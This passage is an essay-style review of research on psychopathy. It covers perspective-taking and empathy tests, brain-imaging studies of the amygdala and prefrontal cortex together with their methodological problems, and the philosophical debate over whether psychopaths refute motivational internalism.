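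An earlier study of prisoners had found that impulsive, antisocial inmates did worse. Flórez and colleagues object that it did not control for age, although its participants ranged from 19 to 71. This omission is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because leaving out age made impulsive inmates in Flórez and colleagues' own sample look better at the test.

They conclude that psychopathy neither improves nor worsens this kind of understanding, but their evidence is too weak to rule out that it worsens it slightly. A correlation of −0.3 would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of 204, but one as small as Song and colleagues found by pooling studies had only about a 44% chance of reaching significance.

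### Noticing a blunder and knowing how it feels

Suppose a wedding guest tells a stranger that the cake is dry, and the stranger turns out to have baked it. To understand the blunder, an onlooker has to realise that the guest did not know who had made the cake and that the baker is hurt. Psychologists use stories like this in faux pas tests because a person can grasp the mistaken belief and still miss the feeling.

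In 2004 Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam gave stories containing social blunders to men with antisocial personality disorder, some of them psychopathic. Chang and colleagues report that men with the disorder passed ordinary false-belief tasks and could identify the blunders, but had difficulty saying how the characters felt afterwards. Other researchers have cited the same study as evidence that psychopathic adults can take another person's perspective. Both readings can be right, since the men understood beliefs better than feelings. A swindler with this pattern would know what a widow believed about him but underestimate how humiliated she would be. The test can't show whether such men are unable to work out the feelings or give them too little thought.

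In 2013 Michael Brook and David Kosson found that psychopathic offenders did worse on a measure of empathic accuracy, which is how closely a person's judgement of someone else's feelings matches what the other person reports feeling. This counts against the view that psychopathic people read feelings normally but don't care about them.

### Callous boys and autistic boys

*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) was the first study to directly compare boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys on tests of both understanding other people and caring about them. It tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16 from English schools, whose teachers rated their conduct and callous-unemotional traits. Twenty-one had serious conduct problems and strong callous-unemotional traits, 23 had conduct problems without strong callous-unemotional traits, 21 were autistic, and 31 formed a comparison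 group.

One test of understanding was a story about a boy who hides some chocolate while a girl is out of the room. The participant has to say where the girl thinks it is. The participant then learns that she watched through the window without the boy noticing, and has to say where he thinks she will look. In the other test, boys watched cartoons of two triangles that moved as though one were trying to trick the other, and described what had happened. The researchers scored how much the descriptions mentioned intentions. The boys also rated how much fear or guilt they would feel in various situations.

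| Average score | Maximum | Callous, with conduct problems | Conduct problems only | Autistic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate story | 14 | 14.00 | 13.65 | 13.20 | 13.93 |
| Intentions of the triangles | 20 | 12.26 | 13.16 | 11.19 | 13.75 |
| Own fear | 4 | 2.28 | 2.54 | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| Own guilt | 4 | 2.89 | 3.27 | 3.43 | 3.35 |

Autistic boys did worse than the comparison group on both tests of understanding but reported normal feelings. Callous boys did not differ significantly from the comparison group in understanding, but they reported less fear and, when they imagined hurting another boy to get something, said they would care less about making him feel bad. Jones and colleagues concluded that callous boys know what others think but don't share their distress, while autistic boys have the opposite difficulty.

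The evidence that the callous boys' understanding was intact is thin. They all got full marks on the chocolate story, so it could not have revealed a subtle weakness. On the triangles, which left room for improvement, they scored closer to the autistic boys than to the comparison group. They fell about 0.6 standard deviations below the comparison group on the triangles and about 0.8 below it on fear. Only the fear gap was statistically significant, but gaps this similar in size are weak evidence that feeling is impaired and understanding intact. The callous boys also had an average IQ of 87, compared with 100 in the comparison group, which might explain their lower scores on the triangles.

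Following children over time can also help show which weakness comes first. Chang and colleagues describe a study in which children's understanding of other people's thoughts at four and a half did not predict callous-unemotional traits at ten. In another, toddlers who responded to someone's distress with anger or hostility had more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy at 23. Toddlers' displays of concern did not predict antisocial personality disorder in adulthood. These findings suggest a difference in emotional response rather than understanding, but Chang and colleagues consider the evidence very preliminary.

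### One trial of the dot task

The experimenters asked everyone in these experiments to think about someone else's mind. A man who does this well in a test might hardly ever do it at home. To measure whether people do this without being asked, researchers need a task in which another person's view is irrelevant but still affects most people.

Dana Samson and colleagues published a perspective-taking task in 2010. The participant is told whether to judge his own view or that of an avatar on the screen. A number appears, say 2, followed by a picture of a room. The avatar stands in the middle, facing the right-hand wall, with one dot on that wall and another on the wall behind him. The participant has to answer, as fast as possible, whether the number matches the dots visible from the view he was told to judge.

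If the question is about the participant's own view, the answer is yes, because he can see both dots. The avatar can see only one, which is irrelevant to the question, yet people typically take about 50 milliseconds longer to answer than when both dots are in front of the avatar. Psychologists call this altercentric interference, and many think it happens because people involuntarily work out what the avatar sees. When the question is about the avatar's view, the correct number is 1, and the dot that only the participant can see slows him down, which is called egocentric interference.

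Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, gave the task to 106 male prisoners in Connecticut, with avatars matched to each man's race. Of these men, 22 were psychopathic, 28 were clearly not, and the rest were in between, according to Isegoria's *A new study looks at how psychopaths see the world*, a blog post that quotes The Atlantic's account. Men with higher psychopathy scores could judge the avatar's view as well as the other men could, and their own view interfered to the usual extent. But when they judged their own view, the avatar's view slowed them less than it slowed the other men.

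Drayton and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may act callously partly because they consider other minds only when it suits them. As *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, explains the idea, they can then avoid thinking about what their actions do to people. In the prison sample, men who showed less interference from the avatar also had more assault charges.

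The cause could equally run the other way. People attend to what matters to them, and a man who has never cared much about others has had little reason to get into the habit of noticing what they see and think. The link with assault charges doesn't settle this, because the PCL-R takes criminal history into account, so the most psychopathic men would tend to have more charges anyway.

The more serious objection is that the dot task may not measure perspective-taking at all. A figure facing right draws the eye to the right, so a participant may be slower to notice a dot on the left. Other researchers got similar effects when they replaced the avatar with an arrow. Langton (2018), in *I Don't See It Your Way*, used photographs of people in one experiment and a live person in the room in another. Participants were slower when that person could see a different number of dots than they could, but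 the same happened when barriers blocked the person's view. If participants had been working out what the person saw, the barriers should have made a difference.

On this reading, the psychopathic prisoners were better at ignoring which way someone else was facing. That would fit Joseph Newman's view that psychopathic people miss whatever is irrelevant to their goal. It would still matter, because people who follow others' gaze learn what interests or frightens those others. But if an arrow also slowed the prisoners less than it slowed other men, the effect would not be specific to other minds. In *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student project at the University of Pennsylvania, Callie Jones set out to study the task's rival explanations alongside psychopathic traits in ordinary people. Jones notes that only Drayton's group had previously used the task to study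 psychopathy.

### Empathy on instruction

Drayton's result resembled one that Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues had published in 2013. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people as they watched videos of one person's hand touching another's, sometimes painfully. The researchers also touched the participants in similar ways to find the brain regions that responded to their own sensations and see whether watching the videos activated those regions too.

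These regions responded less in the offenders when they simply watched the videos, but the gap shrank markedly when the researchers told them to feel with the people shown. Chang and colleagues cite this result to support their view that psychopathic people seldom take another's perspective unprompted, but concede that the interpretation is somewhat speculative because it rests on brain activity alone. The instruction may also have made the offenders watch more carefully. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), Decety, Chen and colleagues concluded that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in psychopathic prisoners.

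This result led Keysers and Gazzola to separate the ability to empathise from the propensity to do it unasked. They suggested that propensity might better predict costly helping. This is plausible, because in everyday life people are rarely told to consider how a stranger feels.

If psychopathic people lack only the habit, a prompt should also change what they do. In *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits*, Mayer and colleagues (2018) showed empathy-inducing and neutral videos to violent offenders and a comparison group. After each video, participants decided how much of a sum of money to share with another person, who had no say in the decision. Both groups gave substantially more after the empathy-inducing videos, which supports the idea that a prompt can awaken concern in violent men. However, the offenders gave less than the comparison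 group after both kinds of video. If only the habit were missing, the prompt should have increased the offenders' giving more than the comparison group's, narrowing the gap.

Steven Gillespie and colleagues collected evidence that autistic people's vicarious brain responses can also be fairly normal under explicit instruction and abnormal without it. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) answered their letter in *Reply*. The evidence blurs the contrast that Jones and colleagues drew between autistic boys who cannot work out what others think and callous boys who can. Both groups might have abilities that they don't use spontaneously, for different reasons.

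The distinction between ability and propensity is useful, but it can protect a theory from refutation. Anyone who believes that psychopathic people understand others can attribute every failure to lack of inclination and every success to ability. Researchers could address this by paying participants for accurate answers on a difficult test. If psychopathic people did worse than others only when unpaid, their weakness would be one of habit or effort. If they still did worse when paid, it would be hard to maintain that they had the full ability.

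### A film and the mistake of reading too much into people

Most tests count wrong answers without distinguishing between kinds of mistake. The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC), a 15-minute film of a dinner party, does distinguish between them. It asks participants what the characters are thinking, feeling or intending. Suppose a guest glances at his watch because he is worried about missing his train. A participant who says that he wants to know the time is under-mentalizing, because the answer misses his worry. A participant who says that he is trying to insult the hostess is over-mentalizing, because the answer reads too much into the glance.

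*Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025) reports on 92 healthy adults who took the test and completed a measure of psychopathic traits. Meaner people did better overall and on questions about thoughts, and they over-interpreted the characters less often. Boldness and disinhibition made no significant difference. Campos and colleagues found almost the reverse pattern in people's ratings of their own understanding, perhaps because mean people have little interest in claiming to be sensitive.

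Meanness might improve scores because mean people see others more clearly, or because they speculate less and so are less likely to imagine hidden motives. The second explanation would fit Drayton's idea of a weak habit of thinking about other minds, although here it would raise the score. The MASC can't distinguish between these explanations because its questions always prompt people to think about other minds, so it doesn't measure whether they would do so unprompted.

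The result comes from only 92 participants and needs to be replicated before others rely on it much. An earlier study, *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies*, tested 55 healthy adults with a short film and found that the effect of psychopathic tendencies depended on other traits. Psychopathic tendencies were associated with poorer scores in combination with autistic traits, but with better scores in combination with mild psychotic experiences, such as unusual suspicions.

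Chang and colleagues describe two studies in which less ordinary samples did worse on the MASC. In one, adolescents with strong callous-unemotional traits were poorer at judging the characters' feelings. In the other, offenders with antisocial personality disorder had marked difficulty. Chang and colleagues add that the film shows a white, middle-class dinner party, so some participants may do badly because the setting is unfamiliar. An offender who does badly for this reason may still read people very well in his own neighborhood.

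## The amygdala and prefrontal cortex in brain scans, 2001 to the present

Researchers hoped that brain scans would avoid the weaknesses of film tests and questionnaires by recording how a man's brain responds to fear or pain in others, regardless of what he says about it. Many of them came to describe psychopathy as a fault in two regions, the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). The scans support that description much less consistently than most reviews suggest.

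### What the scans measure

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which rises in a part of the brain a few seconds after its cells become more active. Researchers usually report a difference between two conditions, such as activity while someone looks at fearful faces minus activity while they look at neutral ones. A "weak response to fear" can therefore mean that the fearful faces had little effect or that the neutral ones had a large effect.

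Structural MRI measures anatomy, such as the volume of the amygdala or the thickness and surface area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Connectivity studies examine the links between regions. If activity in the amygdala and the vmPFC rises and falls together, researchers call the two functionally connected, though a third region could be driving both. Diffusion imaging uses the movement of water along nerve fibres to estimate the condition of the tract connecting the two regions.

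### The studies behind the standard picture

In 2001 Kent Kiehl, Robert Hare and colleagues scanned eight psychopathic prisoners, eight other prisoners and eight people with no criminal record while they memorised lists of words. Unpleasant words normally produce more activity than neutral ones in the amygdala and several connected areas, but the increase was smaller in the psychopathic men.

Other early studies were almost as small. Birbaumer and colleagues (2005) compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other men as they learned that one face signalled a painful stimulus and another did not. According to *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence*, a 2026 review, the offenders lacked activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes and overlaps with the vmPFC. Their amygdala did not respond normally either, and they did not sweat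 in anticipation, although they could say which face came before the pain. This closely resembles knowledge without feeling. However, a later scanning study of fear conditioning in 50 people found 14 places where activity was higher in more psychopathic people and none where it was lower.

Abigail Marsh, Blair and colleagues (2008) studied 36 children and adolescents, 12 with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits, 12 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and 12 with no diagnosis. They looked at fearful, angry and neutral faces and only had to say whether each was male or female. The callous group's amygdala responded less than the others' to fearful faces, but not to angry or neutral ones. Amygdala activity in this group was also less closely connected with vmPFC activity, especially in the children with the most severe symptoms.

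Julian Motzkin, Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2011) looked for the same weak link in adult prisoners. Diffusion scans of 14 psychopathic and 13 other prisoners suggested that the main tract between the vmPFC and the front of the temporal lobe was in poorer condition in the psychopathic men. In scans of 20 psychopathic and 20 other prisoners at rest, activity in the vmPFC and the amygdala was less closely correlated in the psychopathic group.

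Later studies partly confirmed this. *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy* (2015) found that, among 88 prisoners, the more psychopathic had weaker coupling between the right amygdala and the vmPFC when the task did not ask for a moral judgement. When they were asked to judge the same scenes, their judgements were like everyone else's. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* (2021) found weak connections from the amygdala to many regions in psychopathic offenders, but largely failed to find the same pattern in ordinary people with psychopathic traits. Weak connectivity may therefore appear only at very high psychopathy scores, or it may reflect something else about violent offenders.

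### Blair's model

Blair's model attributes the learning he had described in children to the amygdala, which comes to signal that an act is bad after the act has distressed someone. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) combines this signal with what the person expects to gain, and the result guides their choice. The model holds that both steps are weak in psychopathic people. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, summarise the theory as a failure to connect good and bad outcomes with one's own actions.

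Some invented numbers show how the two faults combine. Suppose a widow's savings are worth 10 to whoever swindles her. An ordinary man's amygdala attaches an aversion of 15 to ruining her, so the plan is worth −5 to him and he drops it. If a swindler's amygdala has learned only a third of that aversion, the plan is worth 5 to him. If his vmPFC also gives that weak signal only half its proper weight, the plan is worth 7.5. He can still predict that she will be devastated, because the prediction relies on memory and reasoning, but it does not change the plan's value to him.

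The model predicts a weak amygdala response to distress, weak activity in the vmPFC when people weigh harmful options, and a weak link between the two regions. It only partly fits patients with vmPFC damage, because most of them still condemn selfish harm and rarely attack anyone.

### Imagining one's own pain and someone else's

Decety and colleagues ran one of the larger tests, scanning 121 prisoners, of whom 37 scored 30 or more on the PCL-R and 40 scored 20 or less. The men looked at pictures of hands and feet, some in painful situations such as a finger caught in a door. For some sets they had to imagine this happening to themselves, and for others to someone else.

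When the psychopathic men imagined their own pain, their amygdala responded, as it did in the other men. Their anterior insula, which is active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain, responded more strongly than the low scorers' did. When they imagined someone else's pain, the insula responded less. The amygdala's response to another person's pain was also weaker in men with higher scores on Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective items (r = −0.26), though these scores account for only about 7% of the variation in that response.

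The connection between the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex also changed with the task. When the psychopathic men imagined their own pain, activity in the two regions rose and fell together, but when they imagined someone else's, it moved in opposite directions. This suggests that the link is not permanently damaged.

These results seem to fit the strong form of the claim, in which understanding is intact and only caring is missing. But during the other-person condition the psychopathic men also had weaker responses in the medial prefrontal cortex and the right posterior superior temporal sulcus, which Decety and colleagues list among the regions involved in taking another's perspective. If those regions do what the researchers think, the men were understanding less as well as caring less.

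In the psychopathic men, imagining someone else's pain also produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds when people expect a reward. Decety and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may find others' distress pleasurable. This is a reverse inference, meaning that it infers a mental state from activity in a brain region. Such inferences are unreliable because nearly every region takes part in many mental activities. The men might just have found the pictures interesting, and the researchers did not report asking whether the men enjoyed them.

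In the study by Meffert's group, an instruction to feel with the people in the videos greatly reduced the gap between psychopathic offenders and others. Decety asked the men only to imagine the event happening to someone else, which a man can do without trying to feel anything. This difference in wording might explain why the two studies disagree.

A 2022 study of women in prison, *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, found no significant relation between psychopathy scores and activity anywhere in the brain when the women saw others in pain, but the scores did predict differences in connectivity. The researchers had expected both results, so not every specialist predicts that psychopathic brains will fail to respond to others' pain.

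### Two pooled analyses with opposite answers

Because there were so many small studies, researchers began to pool them. Poeppl, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *A view behind the mask of sanity*, combined 28 functional MRI studies and looked for places in the brain where the reported differences clustered more than chance would predict. Deming and Koenigs did much the same with 25 studies and a different statistical method. The table compares the results of both analyses with Blair's model. "Less" and "more" refer to activity in psychopathic people compared with others.

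| Region | Blair's model | Poeppl and colleagues | Deming and Koenigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala (right side) | Less | Less | More |
| vmPFC | Less | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | No clear prediction | Less | More |
| Front of the insula | No clear prediction | More | No consistent difference |
| Dorsal anterior cingulate cortex | No clear prediction | No consistent difference | Less |

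The two analyses disagree about the direction of the amygdala difference and agree only that there is no consistent difference in the vmPFC. Deming and Koenigs had predicted less activity in both regions, so their own hypothesis also failed.

Deming and Koenigs blame the conflict between the two analyses partly on method. Poeppl's group combined results for particular psychopathic traits with results for total scores, and Deming and Koenigs argue that its technique can let a few studies that report many active locations dominate. Poeppl's group says that it arranged the data to prevent this. Neither point is a good reason to trust one analysis over the other. The two teams searched much the same literature, and a large, general weakness of the amygdala should have appeared with either method.

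Both analyses left out studies that examined only regions chosen in advance, because such studies cannot find a difference anywhere else. Deming and Koenigs counted 68 of these, compared with 50 that searched the whole brain. The 68 include many of the best-known reports of weak amygdala activity. Leaving them out may understate the evidence for Blair's model, because a whole-brain search needs a much stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, so it can miss real differences. The median study in Deming and Koenigs's analysis had 46 participants. A study of that size with two equal groups would have about a 38% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (d = 0.5) at the usual threshold of 0.05, but less than 10% at the threshold of 0.001 common in whole-brain searches. Including the region studies would introduce a different bias, since a team that looks only at the amygdala and finds nothing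 is less likely to publish.

The range of tasks is another problem. In the pooled studies, people told lies, looked at pictures of drugs, split money and judged faces, while Blair's model is mainly about distress. The amygdala has several parts with different functions, and may respond too little in one situation and too much in another. Decety and colleagues cite a study of 200 young adults in which those with stronger interpersonal traits had a weaker amygdala response to fearful faces, and those with a more impulsive lifestyle had a stronger response to angry ones. Such effects could cancel out when pooled. But Deming and Koenigs also ran a preliminary analysis of the social and emotional tasks alone, and still found no sign of a weak amygdala response.

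Two other reviews look more favourable to the standard picture. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (Lenzen, Donges and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of moral thinking and found the same amygdala difference as Poeppl's group. Three of the four researchers had worked on that earlier analysis, so this is hardly an independent replication. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin’s role* (2025) reports that six of seven functional MRI studies of emotional faces found reduced activity related to psychopathy. That count is much less impressive because it includes reductions in any part of the brain, linked to any psychopathy subscale.

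### How null results disappear

In 2017 Stephanie Griffiths and Jarkko Jalava reviewed brain-scan research on people assessed with the PCL-R and found the results too inconsistent to support a particular account of the psychopathic brain. In 2021 they and two colleagues, including Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, asked why other reviewers had been so much more confident.

Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, counted every result in 38 structural MRI studies and found that 507 of 791 comparisons or correlations (64%) were null. In 45 reviews, only 90 of the 1,001 results drawn from these studies (9%) were null.

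Of the 13 amygdala results in the original studies, six were null, four showed a smaller amygdala, one showed a larger amygdala, one showed a difference in shape, and one showed a nonlinear relation with PCL-R scores. Reviewers mentioned amygdala results 116 times, but only three of those mentions were of null results. A reader who saw the same few positive results in review after review could easily mistake them for a large and consistent body of evidence.

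Systematic reviews were no better at reporting null results. Jalava and colleagues found three among the 81 structural effects in *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* (2020), which concludes that abnormalities in the amygdala and related regions appear to go with the core features of psychopathy. Only one of the 45 reviews reported null results in full. Jalava's team does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. The original studies often left null results out of their abstracts and put them in supplementary tables, so reviewers had to search for them.

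Psychopathic brains may still differ from normal ones, even though 64% of the tests found no significant difference. If there were no differences and researchers reported every test, only about 5% should reach significance, but 36% did. Many of the null results also come from studies too small to detect much. On the other hand, journals prefer positive findings, and one unusual sample can produce dozens of them because neighbouring brain regions tend to vary together. One study supplied 312 of the 791 results. The count covers only structural scans, though reviewers had no obvious reason to treat functional scans differently.

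### Larger and newer samples

Pooled structural studies give some support to a difference in the prefrontal cortex. *Common and distinct morphometric correlates of the Dark Triad traits* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found less grey matter in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, and in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of people above a clinical cut-off. It also cites a study of well-functioning adults in which those with higher scores on the interpersonal and affective traits had more grey matter in the amygdala, the opposite of what Blair's model would suggest.

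Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues (2025), in *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, combined three German samples to compare 39 men who scored 20 or more on the PCL-R with 39 others. Among the high scorers, Factor 1 was not significantly linked to the volume of any region after correction for the number of tests. The clearest links were between the impulsive and antisocial traits of Factor 2 and smaller volumes in the thalamus and upper brainstem. With only 39 high scorers, though, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 with Factor 1, even before correction.

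Radecki and colleagues studied a sample many times larger, of 804 American prisoners. Earlier studies had most often reported less grey matter in psychopathic people. In this sample, men with PCL-R scores of 30 or more had a larger cortical surface area than those who scored 20 or less, and their cortex was no thinner. Both findings may be correct, since grey matter volume depends on area and thickness, but the idea that psychopathic people simply have less cortex cannot explain the larger area. The main analysis covered only the cortex, so it does not test the claim about the amygdala.

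Neither cortical thickness nor surface area had any detectable relation to how much understanding or concern the 804 men reported. If differences in the cortex made psychopathic men less concerned, the men with the largest differences should report less concern. Self-reports may be too inaccurate to reveal this pattern, but the structural findings still have no demonstrated connection to empathy.

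### Why a group difference is neither a cause nor a diagnosis

If psychopathic people respond less to others' distress, their brains must also respond differently. A scan can show where the difference occurs but not what caused it. A man who has ignored other people's feelings since childhood might have a less responsive amygdala as a result. Drugs, head injuries and prison can also change the brain, and Radecki's high scorers reported more substance use than the low scorers (an average of 22.3 years, summed across substances, compared with 19.4).

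The amygdala's response also depends on what a man is attending to. In 2013 Christine Larson, Joseph Newman and colleagues scanned 49 prisoners during a version of Newman's experiment with coloured letters and shocks. The psychopathic men's amygdalas responded weakly to the threat only when the men were already concentrating on something else. A scan taken only in that condition would have looked like evidence of a faulty amygdala. To show that the weak response causes callousness, researchers would have to find it in young children before callousness appears, or change it and see whether the person's concern for others changes too.

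Scans are even less useful for diagnosis. Suppose psychopathic prisoners' amygdala responses are on average half a standard deviation below other prisoners', a larger difference than the pooled evidence supports. If a court scans 1,000 prisoners, 200 of whom are psychopathic, and classifies everyone below the midpoint between the two averages as psychopathic, it will correctly identify about 120 of the 200 but also misclassify about 320 of the other 800. A prisoner classified as psychopathic has about a 27% chance of being psychopathic, compared with 20% before the scan.

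A scan cannot show that psychopathy is a real condition, because researchers sort people into groups with the PCL-R before they scan them, and two groups chosen for almost any difference in conduct would probably differ somewhere in the brain. Jalava and colleagues report that lawyers in the United States have nevertheless presented scans of psychopathic defendants in court, including at death-penalty hearings. Fifteen of the 45 reviews they examined recommended practical uses such as predicting crime or judging criminal responsibility, and all fifteen concluded that psychopathy has a basis in the brain.

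## What psychopathy shows about moral judgement and motivation, 2002 to the present

Since 2002, philosophers have used research on psychopathic people in two debates. The first is about whether someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no reluctance at all to do it. Psychopathic people seem to be real examples, if it is true that they know right from wrong but don't care. The second is about whether moral judgement comes from feeling or from reason.

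### Two forms of internalism

Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, imagine a friend who, after arguing with you about charity, comes to agree that people in her position ought to give but has no inclination to give anything. You may suspect that she didn't mean it, and motivational internalists think you must be right. In its unconditional form, their view is that, necessarily, anyone who judges that she ought to do something is at least a little motivated to do it. Other desires can outweigh this motivation, as when a man judges that he ought to visit his sick aunt and wants to go, but stays at home because he wants to watch the football more.

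Externalists agree that people usually want to do what they judge right. But they think the motivation comes from a source separate from the judgement, such as sympathy or a desire to be a good person, and that someone who lacked that source could make the same judgement and be indifferent.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith defended a conditional form of internalism, on which someone who judges that it is right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for a severely depressed woman who is certain that she ought to answer her daughter's letters but has no motivation to do so. Unconditional internalism implies that she doesn't really make the judgement, while Smith can say that she does and that her illness stops it from motivating her.

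The title of Smith's book refers to a conflict between three attractive ideas. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs about facts, and they seem to motivate us by themselves. But beliefs don't usually motivate anyone without a separate desire. For example, knowing that there is beer in the fridge moves only a person who wants beer. Externalists avoid the conflict by denying that moral judgements motivate by themselves. Smith instead argues that believing an act is right means believing that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational, so a rational person who believes this will want to do it.

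He also argued that externalists cannot properly explain why good people's motives change when their moral views do. Suppose a friend convinces a woman over dinner that eating meat is wrong, and she becomes reluctant to order it. Smith thought an externalist would have to credit her with a general desire to do whatever is right, which would mean that she cares about being moral and not about the animals. But she could easily have that desire and also care about the animals.

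### The amoralist

The main challenge to internalism is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as apparently rational and strong-willed, and as seeming to make moral judgements "while remaining utterly indifferent". In 1986 the philosopher David Brink argued that we can imagine such a person, so internalism cannot be a necessary truth. Internalists answer that we are only imagining someone who uses moral words. Real cases promised a way out of this stalemate, and Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite psychopathic and depressed people as examples. The argument from psychopathy runs as follows:

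1. If unconditional internalism is true, nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without having some motivation not to do it.
2. Some psychopathic people sincerely judge that harming others is wrong.
3. Those same people have no motivation not to harm others.
4. Therefore unconditional internalism is false.
5. Those people are also practically rational.
6. Therefore Smith's conditional form is false too.

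The argument needs only one such person, so it doesn't matter that psychopathic people's answers to moral questions differ little from other people's on average. But most research on psychopathy compares groups, and we can't identify such a person from a group average.

Internalists have usually disputed that psychopaths' moral judgements are sincere. R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher rather than the psychologist who devised the psychopathy checklist, pointed out in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people sometimes use "good" as if in inverted commas, to mean what others call good. Smith said the same of the amoralist, whom he compared to a woman blind from birth who has learned to name colours correctly with the help of a machine. Philosophers disagree about whether she understands colour words, so externalists cannot assume that a man understands "wrong" just because he applies it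 correctly. The best evidence that psychopathic offenders know right from wrong comes from a task that asked them to work out which acts other people would condemn, so it is open to this reply.

An internalist could, however, call anyone's moral judgement second-hand if it doesn't move them. To avoid arguing in a circle, he needs some other sign that the judgement is second-hand. One sign would be that the person never disagrees with the people around him. Someone who only reports his society's morality cannot think it mistaken, so if a psychopathic man condemned something most of his neighbours accept, and had nothing to gain by saying so, his judgement would be hard to dismiss as second-hand. Jonathan Glover found varied moral outlooks among forensic patients, which is a hint that such people exist.

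Other internalists say that psychopathic people have a defective concept of wrongness. *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"* (2008), by Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, argues that psychopathic people do not make genuine moral judgements. Such arguments rely heavily on a reported failure by psychopathic people to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. That finding came from ten patients, and a later study of 109 offenders found no link between this failure and total psychopathy scores. The internalist reply may still be true of a few extreme cases, but those are the cases externalists most need for their argument.

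The claim that psychopathic people have no motivation to refrain from wrongdoing is at least as hard to establish. Internalism requires only a little motivation, and someone who commits a crime may have had some that other motives outweighed. A fairer test would offer a choice in which doing wrong brings no advantage. Suppose a man who says that hurting strangers is wrong can press either of two buttons for the same payment, and one of them also gives a stranger a painful shock. If nobody could ever find out what he chose and he had no motivation either way, he should press each about equally often. Even then, it would be hard to prove that he had none. If he had a slight reluctance and avoided the shock 60% of the time, a test of 100 choices would miss it about four times in ten.

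Smith's form of internalism also survives if psychopathic people are practically irrational, as many of them seem to be. Cleckley's patients forged cheques for tiny sums at great risk, and Newman's prisoners kept playing a losing card game. Both groups neglected their own interests as well as other people's. Some philosophers therefore think that the failure affects practical judgements in general, including judgements about what is good for oneself, and that internalists should widen their view to cover them all. This account fits impulsive repeat offenders much better than investment fraudsters who plan for years.

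An internalist cannot call the fraudster irrational merely because his moral judgements do not motivate him, because Smith's view would then be the trivial claim that people are motivated by their moral judgements except when they are not. Zavaliy (2012) argues in *On Rational Amoralists* that calling psychopathic people irrational is either factually false or conceptually problematic. That is too strong as a claim about all of them, but it is right about anyone who pursues his own ends efficiently.

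### Roskies and her critics

Patients with vmPFC damage are in one way better candidates for the amoralist than psychopathic people, because they learned moral concepts normally and lived by them until they were injured. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies called them "walking counterexamples" to internalism. One such patient, EVR, gave sound answers about moral dilemmas while his own life fell apart. Roskies argued that internalists must either weaken their view until it is uninteresting or keep a substantive view that these patients refute.

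Michael Cholbi replied in 2006 that the patients may not hold the moral beliefs they express. He conceded that they reason normally about morality, understand moral concepts and do not use moral words in inverted commas. Roskies (2006) answered him point by point in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*.

Cholbi argued that someone can reason well about morality while believing only conditional statements, such as "if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them". Roskies replied that nobody can answer "Is it wrong to sell people?" from that statement alone, yet the patients with brain injuries answer such questions the way other people do. They must therefore accept that enslaving people is wrong. If Cholbi calls this supposing instead of believing, he has to explain how the injury turned all their old beliefs into suppositions.

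Cholbi also argued that a person who believes something characteristically acts as if they believe it, and that the patients do not. Roskies asked what "characteristically" means here. If it means "always", Cholbi has assumed the internalism he is defending. If it means "usually", there will be exceptions, and the patients may be among them. This seems to me her strongest reply, because it also applies to anyone who infers from a psychopathic man's crimes that he doesn't believe they are wrong.

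Cholbi's most original argument was that we should not trust the patients' reports of their own moral beliefs, because they are poor judges of other people's minds. He held that a person can justifiably attribute a belief to himself only if he can justifiably attribute it to others. Roskies pointed out that Fermat knew he believed his last theorem, though he had no justification for thinking anyone else did. This example refutes only the strict wording of Cholbi's principle. Roskies's better answer was that the patients pass ordinary false-belief tests and fail only tests that also require them to recognise a feeling, such as those about social blunders.

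Roskies therefore has the stronger argument about whether the patients have moral beliefs. It is much less clear that they lack motivation, and Kennett and Fine had replied that they may be motivated. The patients judged invented cases, while the evidence of their indifference comes mostly from their private lives. Nobody asked EVR whether he thought his disastrous business venture was wrong when he entered it. The patients had normal skin responses to disturbing pictures when they had to describe the pictures, so they may react normally when they think explicitly about what is at stake. They also refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game, which hardly suggests indifference to fairness.

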